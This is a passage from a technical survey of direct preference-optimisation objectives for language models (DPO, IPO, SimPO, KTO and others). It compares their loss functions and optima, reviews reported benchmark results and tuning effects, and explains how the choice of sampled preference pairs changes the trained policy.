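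Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandit problems, in which the policy makes a single choice from a fixed list of options. The first problem had three responses and three judgements: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. The policy had three adjustable numbers, one per response, and training ran for 18,000 steps. With DPO, the policy ended up always choosing a at every β they tried. With IPO, it stayed close to the uniform reference policy when β was large. At β = 1, IPO's closed form gives probabilities of 45% for a, 32% for b and 23% for c.

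The second problem was about a response, c, that never wins. Such responses are common in real data, since a response that appears only once has an even chance of losing its only comparison. Azar and colleagues report that DPO drove the probability of c to zero at every β, while IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on β. Their description seems to contain a mistake, though, because the printed dataset compares only a with b, with each winning once, and neither loss function would change the probability of c on that data. The result makes sense if the dataset also had a comparison in which c lost to b.

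A larger test had 1,000 responses that people liked equally, so the right policy was uniform, and 1,000 random comparisons between them. Each response appeared in only two comparisons on average, so by chance about 230 won every comparison they were in, and about as many lost every one. DPO put nearly all the probability on a few of the responses that always won, and raising β barely helped. IPO also failed at small β but came close to uniform at large β. With 100 responses and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the uniform policy as the data grew, and IPO needed far fewer comparisons.

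These results confirm the mathematics, but they are weak evidence about language models, because Azar and colleagues didn't train one. Each response in their experiments had its own parameter, so what the policy learned from a judgement about one response didn't carry over to similar ones. In a language model, thousands of pairs share the same parameters, and conflicting judgements on similar pairs can limit the margins even if each pair has only one label. The bandit training also ran until the policies settled, whereas people usually stop DPO early. In the larger tests, the correct result was to learn nothing, which favours whichever method moves the policy less at a given β. Azar and colleagues call for tests on language models, but they overstate their results when they write that the experiments are "sufficient to prove" that IPO is better suited to sampled preferences.

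Some of the same researchers later ran such a test in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which compared IPO with DPO on summarisation. It used versions of both methods in which the policy generates new pairs during training.

### The same order with different spacing

With enough judgements per pair, the difference between DPO and IPO is smaller than the bandit experiments suggest. Assume unlimited data, responses drawn independently from the sampling distribution, and a policy that can represent any distribution. Also assume that no preference is unanimous, so that DPO has a finite optimum. Let s(y) be the implicit reward of a response. Setting the derivative of each loss to zero gives one condition per response:

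$$\text{DPO:}\quad \sum_{y'} \mu(y')\,\sigma\big(s(y) - s(y')\big) = w(y)$$

$$\text{IPO:}\quad \sum_{y'} \mu(y')\,\Big[\tfrac{1}{2} + s(y) - s(y')\Big] = w(y)$$

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) derive equivalent conditions in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. Both require the average win rate that the implicit rewards predict for y to equal its true average win rate. DPO predicts each preference with the logistic function, and IPO with a linear function.

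Both left-hand sides increase with s(y), and each is the same function for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate has a higher implicit reward under either loss. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove this for DPO in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* and note that IPO's explicit objective is the average win rate. They call the average win rate the normalised Borda count, after a voting rule that ranks candidates by how many rivals voters place below them.

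The DPO margin grows much faster than the IPO margin as preferences approach 100%. In the two-response case, changing the preference for A from 60% to 99% multiplies the DPO margin by 11, from 0.41 to 4.6, but the IPO margin by only 5, from 0.1 to 0.49.

The shared order applies to implicit rewards, which measure how much more likely a response has become relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy strongly favours some responses, the different spacing of these rewards under DPO and IPO can change which response the trained policy produces most often. But as β approaches zero, both policies concentrate on the response with the highest average win rate. In a simulation by Hu and colleagues with three responses and preferences between 67% and 86%, DPO and IPO converged on the same response at β = 0.00001.

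Under these assumptions, switching from DPO to IPO changes how strongly training favours some responses over others, but never the order in which it ranks them. Changing the sampling distribution can change that order, because it changes which responses each one is compared with when its win rate is averaged.

### An example that doesn't fit

One result in the paper by Azar and colleagues seems to contradict the shared order. They constructed preferences among four responses, with a cycle among the first three. Each row shows how often people prefer that response to the one in each column:

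| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 50% | 99% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Response 2 | 1% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 0.38 |
| Response 3 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Response 4 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 0.69 |

They report that at β = 0.1, IPO picks response 4 and DPO picks response 1. They say DPO picks response 1 because it beats response 2 99% of the time, which "heavily skews the preference" towards it.

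This doesn't follow from the DPO loss. With a uniform reference policy and uniform sampling, response 4 has the highest average win rate, so it has the highest implicit reward under DPO. Solving the conditions above at β = 0.1 gives response 4 a probability of 78% under IPO and over 99.9% under DPO. Response 4 also ranks first when the log-odds are averaged directly, as in the ΨPO objective, with an average of 0.82 against 0.60 for response 1.

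It's not clear what produced the reported result. Uneven sampling could rank response 1 first, for example if response 2 made up most of the sample, but then IPO would prefer response 1 too. The cause may be the small number of sampled comparisons or a detail of the training run. Either way, the example isn't good evidence that the two methods choose different responses when data are plentiful.

### One target for every pair

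IPO's protection against unanimous labels also prevents it from distinguishing weak preferences from strong ones when each pair has only one judgement. With many judgements per pair, an 80% majority and a 20% minority have opposite targets, and the resulting gap reflects how strong the preference is. With one judgement, the target is a reward margin of 0.5 whether the chosen response is slightly better or the rejected one is nonsense. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) describes this as amplifying the signal from pairs with a small true difference and damping it for pairs with a large one.

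The squared loss can even make the easy pairs dominate training. At β = 0.1, a pair with no gap yet is 5 nats short of the target and has a loss of 25. A pair with a gap of 20 nats, perhaps because the model has learned from similar pairs that the rejected response is bad, overshoots by 15 nats and has a loss of 225. Training then does more to shrink the gap on the pair the model already gets right than to widen the gap on the other.

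The target also doesn't depend on response length. A gap of 5 nats requires an average shift of about 0.07 nats per token if both responses have 37 tokens, the average in TL;DR, but only 0.008 if both have 305, the average in UltraFeedback.

Rho contrasts this with DPO, which is meant to match the true reward margin of each pair. That is appropriate if many judgements provide evidence about the pair, directly or through similar pairs. For an isolated pair with one label, DPO also treats slight and large differences alike, since its margin grows without limit in both cases. In practice, DPO lets a margin keep growing where many pairs agree, while IPO pulls it back to 0.5.

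Hu and colleagues identify a related limitation of both losses. They consider a reference policy that does badly on some prompts but already matches people's preferences on others, producing each response in proportion to its Bradley–Terry strength. Under mild assumptions, they prove that neither DPO nor IPO can improve the policy on the first group of prompts without making it worse on the second, because a single β applies to all of them. Rho addresses the uniform target by varying the strength of the signal from pair to pair, and several other objectives give each pair its own target margin.

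## Other direct objectives and how they compare on the same data

Later objectives keep the basic approach of DPO and IPO, which use each preference pair to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. They change the shape of the loss, the target margin, the role of the reference policy, or the kind of judgement they train on. Many of the papers that introduced them reported better results than DPO, but most of those advantages shrink or disappear when researchers tune the objectives with similar care on the same pairs.

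### The shape of the loss

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat direct objectives as binary classification. The reward margin m is the score for predicting which of two responses people chose, and the loss is a function f(m) averaged over the pairs. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), gives DPO, a squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), gives a version of SLiC.

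Other textbook losses give new objectives. The truncated squared loss, (max(0, 1 − m))², matches IPO's loss until the margin m reaches the target and is zero beyond it. It would therefore not shrink the margin on pairs that the model already gets right, as IPO tends to. Tang and colleagues also extend DPO's equivalence result to the whole family. The policy that minimises one of these losses is the best KL-regularised policy for a reward model fitted with the same loss.

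SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback), which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the hinge to raw log-probabilities, without a reference policy. Liu and colleagues give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC\text{-}HF}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log\pi(y_w \mid x) + \log\pi(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log\pi(y^* \mid x)$$

The first term raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, with constant strength, until it is δ higher, and then has no effect. The second term trains the model to imitate a good response y*, taken from either the fine-tuning data or the best of the fine-tuned model's own answers. The loss has no reference policy, so it relies on this second term to keep the model producing sensible text.

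The shape of the loss matters when people disagree. DPO's margin grows with the size of the majority. It is 0.41 when 60% of people prefer A to B and 4.6 when 99% do. With the hinge, the majority's push is stronger than the minority's at every gap below δ, so both cases end at exactly δ (leaving aside the imitation term) and the gap doesn't show how large the majority was. This matters less than it might seem, because most datasets have only one judgement per pair.

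### Target margins

ODPO, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell introduced in 2024, adds an offset Δ to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma(m - \Delta)$$

The offset can be larger for pairs with a stronger preference. With Δ = 3, each pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.95 instead of 0.5, and the weight only falls to 0.5 when the margin reaches 3. The margin keeps growing after that, but more slowly. A target margin in a logistic loss therefore delays the weakening of the gradient, whereas IPO moves the margin toward its target from either side.

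Using the same offset for every pair exaggerates mild preferences proportionally more than strong ones. If 60% of people prefer A and the data include both orders, an offset of 3 raises the final margin from 0.41 to 2.3. If 95% prefer A, the margin rises from 2.9 to 5.9.

Two methods from 2025 set a separate target for each pair, but they follow nearly opposite rules. γ-PO, which Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, raises the target for pairs on which the policy already has a large margin and lowers it for those with a margin near zero. They reason that close pairs often have unreliable labels. γ-PO works with any objective based on a margin. Rho's MADPO strengthens the signal from close pairs and weakens it for clear ones, on the assumption that close pairs are the most informative. It trains a separate reward model to estimate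 the true gap between two responses, then aims for that gap multiplied by a factor above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for clear ones.

Both papers report gains over DPO. Adding γ-PO to DPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by 1.0 to 2.8 points. Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B on TL;DR and had a language model compare MADPO's summaries with DPO's, counting a win only if the model chose the same summary in both orders. MADPO won 31 to 35 percentage points more often than it lost, depending on the sampling temperature.

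The two rules can be compatible. Two responses can be close because they are about equally good, which makes the label nearly random, or because one is only subtly better. The right treatment depends on which kind of pair is more common in the dataset.

MADPO's gain may also come from favoring human labels that agree with its reward model. MADPO reaches its targets by weighting the pairs, and when it amplifies close pairs, it gives less weight to those whose labels disagree with the reward model. If the estimated gap is 1 and the factor is 2, a pair has a weight of 1.20 when its label agrees and 0.44 when it disagrees. In Rho's ablation, amplification produced nearly all of the improvement. MADPO is a partial return to the two-stage method because it needs the reward model that DPO removed.

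### Objectives without a reference policy

A reference policy takes memory or an extra pass over the data, and it may be a poor model to stay close to. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), from Meng, Xia and Chen in 2024, replaces the log ratio with the policy's average log-probability per token. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

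where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a fixed target margin. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, a pair reaches its target when the chosen response averages 0.5 nats per token more than the rejected one, which makes its typical token 1.65 times as likely.

β means something different here. In DPO it sets the pull towards the reference policy, but in SimPO it only scales the gap. Nothing in the SimPO loss keeps the policy near its starting point, so that job falls to a small learning rate and a short training run.

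ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization), from Hong, Lee and Thorne in 2024, also merges supervised fine-tuning and preference learning into one stage. Let p be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, so that log p is its average log-probability per token. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda \log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

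The first term trains the model to imitate the chosen response, and the second raises that response's odds relative to those of the rejected response. When both values of p are small, the odds are close to p, so the second term is almost the SimPO loss with β = 1 and no target margin.

### Why objectives divide by length

DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so small per-token changes add up to more in longer responses. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.02 nats. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the chosen response's log-probability rises by 2 nats more than the rejected one's, although the model hasn't learned anything that distinguishes them. When the chosen responses in a dataset tend to be longer, this is an easy way to reduce the loss, and it favours policies that write more.

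Without a reference policy, summing token log-probabilities causes the opposite problem and puts longer responses at a disadvantage. If every token has a probability of one half, a response that is about 100 tokens longer starts 69 nats behind. If the longer response is the preferred one, training with SLiC-HF would have to make up that whole difference before the hinge loss reaches zero.

Averaging over tokens removes both effects. In the first example, each response gains 0.02 nats per token, so the gap doesn't change. But the average is not the logarithm of a probability distribution over responses, so the derivation that links DPO to the RLHF objective doesn't apply. The average can also rank a response higher when the model is less likely to produce it. A 200-token response at −0.5 nats per token has a better average than a 50-token response at −0.6, but the model is e^70 times less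 likely to write it. Each token in a long response also counts for less, so one wrong number in a 300-token solution barely changes its score.

Jang and colleagues provide a fairly clean test of normalisation because they trained their own objective, IRPO, both with and without it. IRPO resembles SimPO, but it takes the target margin for each pair from a second model that learns to distinguish chosen from rejected responses. In one setup with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, normalisation lowered the raw AlpacaEval win rate from 45.3% to 35.2% but raised the length-controlled win rate from 40.0% to 41.3%. In another setup with the same model, the raw win rate fell from 51.2% to 44.0% and the length-controlled one rose from 48.3% to 52.3%. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the raw win rate fell by almost 9 points and the length-controlled one hardly moved. Both improved only with the base version of Mistral.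 In most of these setups, normalisation seems to have removed wins that came from longer responses.

### Single ratings and ties

People often rate one answer with a thumbs up or down instead of comparing two. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) learns from such ratings. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, which describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let r be the log ratio between the policy's and the reference policy's probability for a response. The loss is

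$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{for a good response} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big)\big] & \text{for a bad response} \end{cases}$$

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Sampling from the policy would be slow, so KTO estimates z₀ by matching each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt. The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for having more ratings of one kind than the other.

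KTO's push is strongest when r equals z₀ and fades in both directions, falling to 18% of its full strength at β(r − z₀) = ±3. It therefore has little effect on responses whose labels strongly contradict what the policy has learned, whereas DPO pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly. KTO's weaker push limits the damage from mistaken labels, but it also means the policy learns little from responses that are correctly labelled but difficult. Like the hinge loss, KTO also fails to capture how strong a preference is. If 60% of people call a response good, the net push on it is upwards however high its reward already is, just as it would be if 99% did.

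Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO handles contradictory judgements better than DPO. They prove that DPO's optimum can leave the minority's choice more likely than the majority's if the reference policy strongly favours it, while a KTO update moves probability towards the majority's choice. But this compares DPO's end point with the direction of a KTO step. DPO also moves probability towards the majority's choice, though in such cases it stops before that choice becomes the more likely one.

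The format does give KTO a practical advantage. On Llama-7B, it still outperformed DPO when trained with 90% of the good responses removed and λ_D raised to compensate. With Mistral-7B on the OpenAssistant dataset, KTO's responses beat the fine-tuning targets 63% of the time using one response per prompt, against 60% for DPO using the full pairs. The margins of error were nearly 4 points, so the results are similar, but KTO used 72% less data.

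Another kind of judgement that DPO can't express is a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replaced the Bradley–Terry model with two older models that allow for them. In the one by Rao and Kupper, a response wins only if its advantage exceeds a threshold α:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(m - \alpha)\,\sigma(-m - \alpha)$$

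With α set to about 1.1, two equally good responses tie half the time. For clear preferences, the resulting loss, DPO-RK, is the same as ODPO with a fixed offset, and for ties it pushes the margin towards zero.

The experiments with DPO-RK used a 7-billion-parameter model for translation and Pythia-2.8B for TL;DR. Adding pairs of nearly equal quality to ordinary DPO's training data, with the marginally better response as the winner, lowered quality at almost every distance from the reference policy. DPO-RK trained with the same pairs labelled as ties avoided that loss. It reached about the same quality as DPO trained on clear pairs while staying closer to the reference policy. It was also better at recognising ties. On held-out translations at β = 0.1, DPO-RK identified 72% of ties and 75% of clear preferences, compared with 33% and 87% for margins from DPO trained on clear pairs.

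In the table of objectives, m is the reward margin, h is the log-ratio gap (so m = βh), d is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses, and a is the difference between their average log-probabilities per token.

| Objective | Loss | Reference policy | Target margin | Push once the margin is large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | Yes | None | Fades but never stops |
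| IPO | (h − 1/(2β))² | Yes | 0.5 for every pair | Reverses above the target |
| SLiC-HF | max(0, δ − d), plus imitation | No | δ | Stops at δ; imitation continues |
| ODPO | −log σ(m − Δ) | Yes | Δ, fixed or per pair | Fades beyond Δ |
| γ-PO with DPO | −log σ(m − γᵢ) | Yes | Higher for clear pairs | Fades beyond γᵢ |
| MADPO | −log σ(m), weighted | Yes | Estimated gap times a factor | Fades |
| SimPO | −log σ(βa − γ) | No | γ | Fades beyond γ |
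| ORPO | −log σ(log odds ratio), plus imitation | No | None | Fades; imitation continues |
| KTO | 1 − σ(±β(r − z₀)), one response at a time | Yes | None | Fades, also for very wrong responses |
| DPO-RK | −log σ(m − α), with a separate loss for ties | Yes | α, or 0 for ties | Fades; ties pull back to 0 |

### Eight objectives with similar tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison. They trained the same fine-tuned model on the same pairs with each objective, trying at least six values of β and usually three or four learning rates. They also gave ORPO a β and a separate fine-tuning stage, neither of which is in the original method. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

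Besides DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, the comparison includes four *pointwise* objectives, which raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one separately, instead of acting on the gap between them. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B on TL;DR and for Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback. For the 3B model, GPT-4o compared 500 summaries with those in the dataset. The 8B model was tested on Arena-Hard, 500 demanding user prompts on which a judge compares the model's answers with those of an early GPT-4.

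| Objective | Type | TL;DR win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | Best β, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 35.6% | 2.6% | – |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% | 0.003 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% | 0.001 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% | 1.0 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% | 0.5 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% | 0.003 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% | 0.0003 |
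| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% | 0.0003 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% | 0.1 |

On TL;DR, seven of the eight are within 2.4 points of each other. On Arena-Hard, the four pairwise objectives are within 2.5 points, and each has a margin of error of nearly 2 points. The theoretical differences between DPO and IPO are hard to see in these numbers, and so is the effect of dropping the reference policy.

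After tuning, the only remaining difference was between pairwise and pointwise objectives. All four pairwise objectives beat all four pointwise ones on the 8B model. There are 70 ways to split eight objectives into two groups of four, so this result would have a 1 in 70 chance if the grouping made no difference. Mistral 7B showed the same separation. On mathematics problems with Qwen 2.5, pairwise objectives matched or exceeded pointwise ones. The 3B model showed no clear separation on UltraFeedback. The grouping is imperfect because Cal-DPO, which is counted as pointwise, also has a comparison in its loss. Length normalisation and the reference policy can't explain the separation, because each group includes objectives with and without them.

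Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise objectives waste some of the model's capacity. Raising the scores of both responses to a prompt by the same amount doesn't change which is better, and it doesn't affect a pairwise loss. Pointwise losses keep adjusting these overall levels, even on easy pairs. The difference would appear on tasks of moderate difficulty, because easy tasks leave capacity to spare and neither type of objective performs well on very hard ones. This fits their results and some small controlled experiments, but with so few combinations of model and task it is still a hypothesis.

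The best values of β suggest why the pairwise objectives perform so similarly. IPO's 0.001 corresponds to about 0.004 in DPO, given the factor of about four between the two scales. SimPO divides by response length, so its 1.0 corresponds to about 0.0033 at 305 tokens, the average length of an UltraFeedback response. Tuning seems to have brought the three objectives to about the same effective β. The match is looser on the 3B model, where DPO did best at 0.01 and SimPO again at 1.0.

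These values are also far below DPO's usual default of 0.1, so a narrow search can understate a baseline's performance. Rho tried no β below 0.01 and found that MADPO's win rate against IPO exceeded its loss rate by 65 to 68 points, about twice MADPO's lead over DPO. In the TL;DR experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues, IPO did best at β = 0.005 and matched DPO. The two experiments used different models, but Rho's IPO baseline was probably too weakly trained.

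Training in separate stages mattered more than the choice among pairwise losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 8B model with ORPO in its original one-stage form, using only UltraFeedback data, and got a length-controlled win rate of 14.8%. Fine-tuning first and then using only ORPO's preference term raised it to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Putting the imitation term back into the second stage lowered it to 13.4%. Using 5% to 10% of the usual fine-tuning data gave at least 95% of the full score.

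### Comparisons that disagree

Other papers report larger differences. In Jang and colleagues' four setups, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 4 to 8 points higher than DPO's. Sun and colleagues also found SimPO ahead on all four of their models, by 1 to 7.5 points. This lead depends partly on the measure. On Arena-Hard's raw win rate, SimPO was only 1 to 2 points ahead of DPO in three of Jang and colleagues' four setups, and Sun and colleagues found it slightly behind DPO on Llama 3.

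Results for the same objective also vary widely between papers. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraChat and then trained it on UltraFeedback. IPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 11.5%, about half of SimPO's 21.8%. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same model and datasets, and IPO came first with 24.5%. The fine-tuned models had similar win rates before preference training, at 7.5% and 6.9%. Jang and colleagues describe their results as best-tuned, so evaluation settings may explain some of the difference, but a wider search over β is the most likely cause. When results for one objective differ by 13 points between papers, a 5-point lead of one objective over another is hard to interpret.

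The experiments by Jang and colleagues also show how much the preference pairs matter. They trained the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct model on two sets of pairs, the second labelled by the reward model ArmoRM. Using the second set instead of the first raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 39.0% to 46.6% and IPO's from 35.9% to 48.0%, but KTO's by just 1 point. Switching from DPO to SimPO added only 4.5 points on the first set and 4.1 on the second.

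The evidence conflicts most on KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and found that KTO solved 53.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, against 40.0% for DPO. When they replaced KTO's loss with one that, like DPO's, keeps adjusting the model on very wrong responses, the score fell to 42.5%. KTO's advantage in this experiment therefore seems to come mostly from the shape of its loss. But other settings of KTO's β and λ_D gave scores from 43% to 54%, a range almost as wide as the gap with DPO. Most of their experiments also used DPO's default learning rate for every method, although they found that KTO works best at 2 to 10 times DPO's rate.

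On AlpacaEval, by contrast, Jang and colleagues found that KTO's length-controlled win rate was below DPO's in all four setups. On Arena-Hard, KTO was behind DPO in three setups and slightly ahead with Mistral-7B-Instruct. APO-Zero is KTO with z₀ set to zero and equal weights, applied to both responses in a pair. In the tuned comparison, it had the highest score on TL;DR and was the best pointwise objective on Arena-Hard, 1.7 points behind DPO. With paired data and careful tuning, KTO's loss probably performs about as well as DPO's on chat, or slightly worse. Its main attraction is that it can use ratings that DPO can't.

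### Direct objectives and PPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a simplified version of PPO that uses no reward model and generates no new responses. It gives each chosen response in the data a reward of +1 and each rejected one −1. They compared it with DPO, SLiC and a form of conditional fine-tuning on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, using a mixture of Anthropic HH and two other preference datasets. The simplified PPO did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. DPO and the simplified PPO beat the other two methods by a statistically significant amount only at 13 billion parameters and above. Below that size, none of the methods improved much on fine-tuning alone.

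Full PPO is harder to compare on equal terms, because switching from DPO to PPO changes both the loss and the responses that the policy learns from. Gorbatovski and colleagues cite several studies that found limits to offline objectives in comparisons with RLHF, including *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024). In their own experiments, they used only fixed pairs to isolate the effect of the loss, and they caution that the advantage of pairwise objectives may not carry over to training on newly generated responses.

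## Why the choice of pairs changes the optimum

In one ideal case, the choice of pairs in a fixed dataset has no effect on the policy that DPO converges to. This happens when people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the policy can represent any distribution, and the pairs cover every possible response. A single set of scores then predicts every preference correctly. Comparing some pairs more often than others adds evidence about those scores but doesn't change them.

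Chen and colleagues proved this and its converse, that if DPO's optimum is the same for every sampling distribution, preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model. The converse holds because if almost all the sampled responses are A and B, the optimum has to match people's preference between those two. If the optimum never changes with the sampling, it must match the preference in every other pair as well, so one set of scores fits all the preferences.

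Real preferences, models and datasets probably violate all three assumptions.

### Preferences that no scores can fit

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences are from the Bradley–Terry model. Write f(y, y′) for the log-odds that people prefer y to y′. Under the model, these log-odds are a difference between two scores, so adding them up around any three responses gives zero:

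$$(s_1 - s_2) + (s_2 - s_3) + (s_3 - s_1) = 0$$

The same sum for people's actual preferences is the *curl* of the three responses:

$$\mathrm{curl} = f(y_1, y_2) + f(y_2, y_3) + f(y_3, y_1)$$

If the curl isn't zero, no scores can reproduce all three preferences. In a cycle where each preference has probability two thirds, each log-odds is 0.69 and the curl is 2.08.

Preferences can have a curl without forming a cycle. Suppose people follow the Bradley–Terry model with scores of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, but answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. They then choose A over B 84.3% of the time, and B over C equally often. Scores fitted to these two figures predict that people choose A over C 96.6% of the time, but the true figure is 93.4%.

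*Triangle-curl* is the average squared curl of three responses drawn independently from the sampling distribution. It is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) also study when comparisons fit the model. They start from the distribution of the comparisons instead of assuming a fit.

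Wills and colleagues relate triangle-curl to the *excess loss*, the gap between the DPO loss and the lowest loss that any predictor of preferences could reach, including predictors that evaluate both responses together instead of scoring each one separately. With unrestricted scores, the smallest possible excess loss is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. It is at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl if all true and predicted preferences lie between δ and 1 − δ.

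In the two-thirds cycle with equal sampling, the triangle-curl is 0.96, so the bounds are about 0.018 and 0.040. The exact excess loss, with all three scores equal, is 0.038.

A larger model can't remove this error. Wills and colleagues proved that a large enough neural network can get arbitrarily close to the best possible scores, but even those scores give each response only one number. More data doesn't remove the error either, since it only improves the estimate of those scores. The lower bound doesn't cover unanimous preferences, because their log-odds are infinite.

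The paper is purely theoretical and leaves estimating triangle-curl to future work. An estimate would need repeated judgements on every pair among the same three responses, which many datasets lack. It's therefore unclear how large the error is in practice.

### How the opponents change the ranking

When no scores fit every pair, the best fit is a compromise in which frequent pairs count for more. For IPO, the effect of sampling is easy to calculate, because its optimal policy multiplies the reference policy by e^(w/β), where w is a response's average win rate. In the following example, people slightly prefer response 1 to both of the others, and strongly prefer response 2 to response 3:

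| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Average win rate, equal sampling | Average win rate, weights 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 50% | 55% | 55% | 0.533 | 0.528 |
| Response 2 | 45% | 50% | 95% | 0.633 | 0.523 |
| Response 3 | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0.333 | 0.275 |

With equal sampling, IPO ranks response 2 first because response 2 beats response 3 so often. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, IPO gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 26%, 71% and 4%. If response 3 makes up only a tenth of the sample, the probabilities are 49%, 47% and 4%, and response 1 ranks first.

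The preferences are the same in both cases. Response 1's win rate is 0.05 higher than response 2's when the opponent is response 1 or 2, and 0.40 lower when the opponent is response 3. Response 1 therefore ranks first only if response 3 makes up less than a ninth of the sample. DPO's top-ranked response changes at the same point, because DPO ranks responses by the same average win rates.

This example is a small version of one that Chen and colleagues constructed for any number of responses. In theirs, one response beats all the others, but the sampling distribution can put it anywhere in the ranking except last. They also proved that for every fixed sampling distribution, there are preferences under which one response beats every other but IPO does not rank it first.

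For any given preferences with such a winner, though, some sampling distribution ranks it first. Sampling the winner most of the time is enough, because every other response then usually faces an opponent that most people prefer, so its average win rate is below one half. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic, since good models write better responses more often than a uniform sampler would. But choosing such a distribution requires some idea of which response is best before collecting the comparisons.

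Sometimes no sample gets the whole order right. Suppose people prefer response 1 to 2 and response 3 to 4 each 51% of the time. They prefer 1 to 3 and 2 to 4 each 75% of the time, 1 to 4 55% of the time, and 2 to 3 95% of the time. To rank 1 above 2, responses 1 and 2 must make up more than 20 times as much of the sample as 3 and 4. To rank 3 above 4, responses 3 and 4 must make up more than 20 times as much as 1 and 2.

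Such problems can't occur if preferences are *strongly transitive*, meaning that if people prefer A to B and B to C, their preference for A over C is at least as strong as each of the other two. The better of any two responses then does at least as well against every opponent, so no weighting of the opponents can reverse their order. Bradley–Terry preferences are strongly transitive, as are many that don't fit the model. The preferences in the table violate the condition because people prefer 1 to 3 only 55% of the time, but 2 to 3 95% of the time.

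Sampling can still change how far apart the responses end up. Suppose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a score of 2 for A and 1 for B, and IPO trains with β = 0.1. If nearly all opponents have a score of 1.5, A's average win rate is 0.245 higher than B's, and training multiplies A's probability relative to B's by about 12. If nearly all opponents have a score of −3, both responses almost always win, so their win rates differ by only 0.011 and the multiplier is about 1.12. DPO's margin is 1 in both cases, so only IPO depends on the choice of pairs here.

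Chen and colleagues prove that sampling the best responses more often widens IPO's gaps whenever preferences are strongly transitive and the better response gains most of its advantage against strong opponents. They show that this holds among the good responses when there are a few of them and a long tail of bad ones. The policy then gets better at distinguishing good responses but becomes less diverse. They prove a weaker result for DPO. When preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model and the gaps are already large, sampling slightly more evenly, or sampling the lowest-ranked response slightly more often, reduces a weighted average of the gaps.

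### Pairs generated by the model being trained

In iterative training, the policy from one round writes the responses that people compare in the next. Developers sometimes replace the reference policy with the latest model as well. Chen and colleagues describe both practices with one formula for IPO:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\; e^{w_t(y)/\beta}$$

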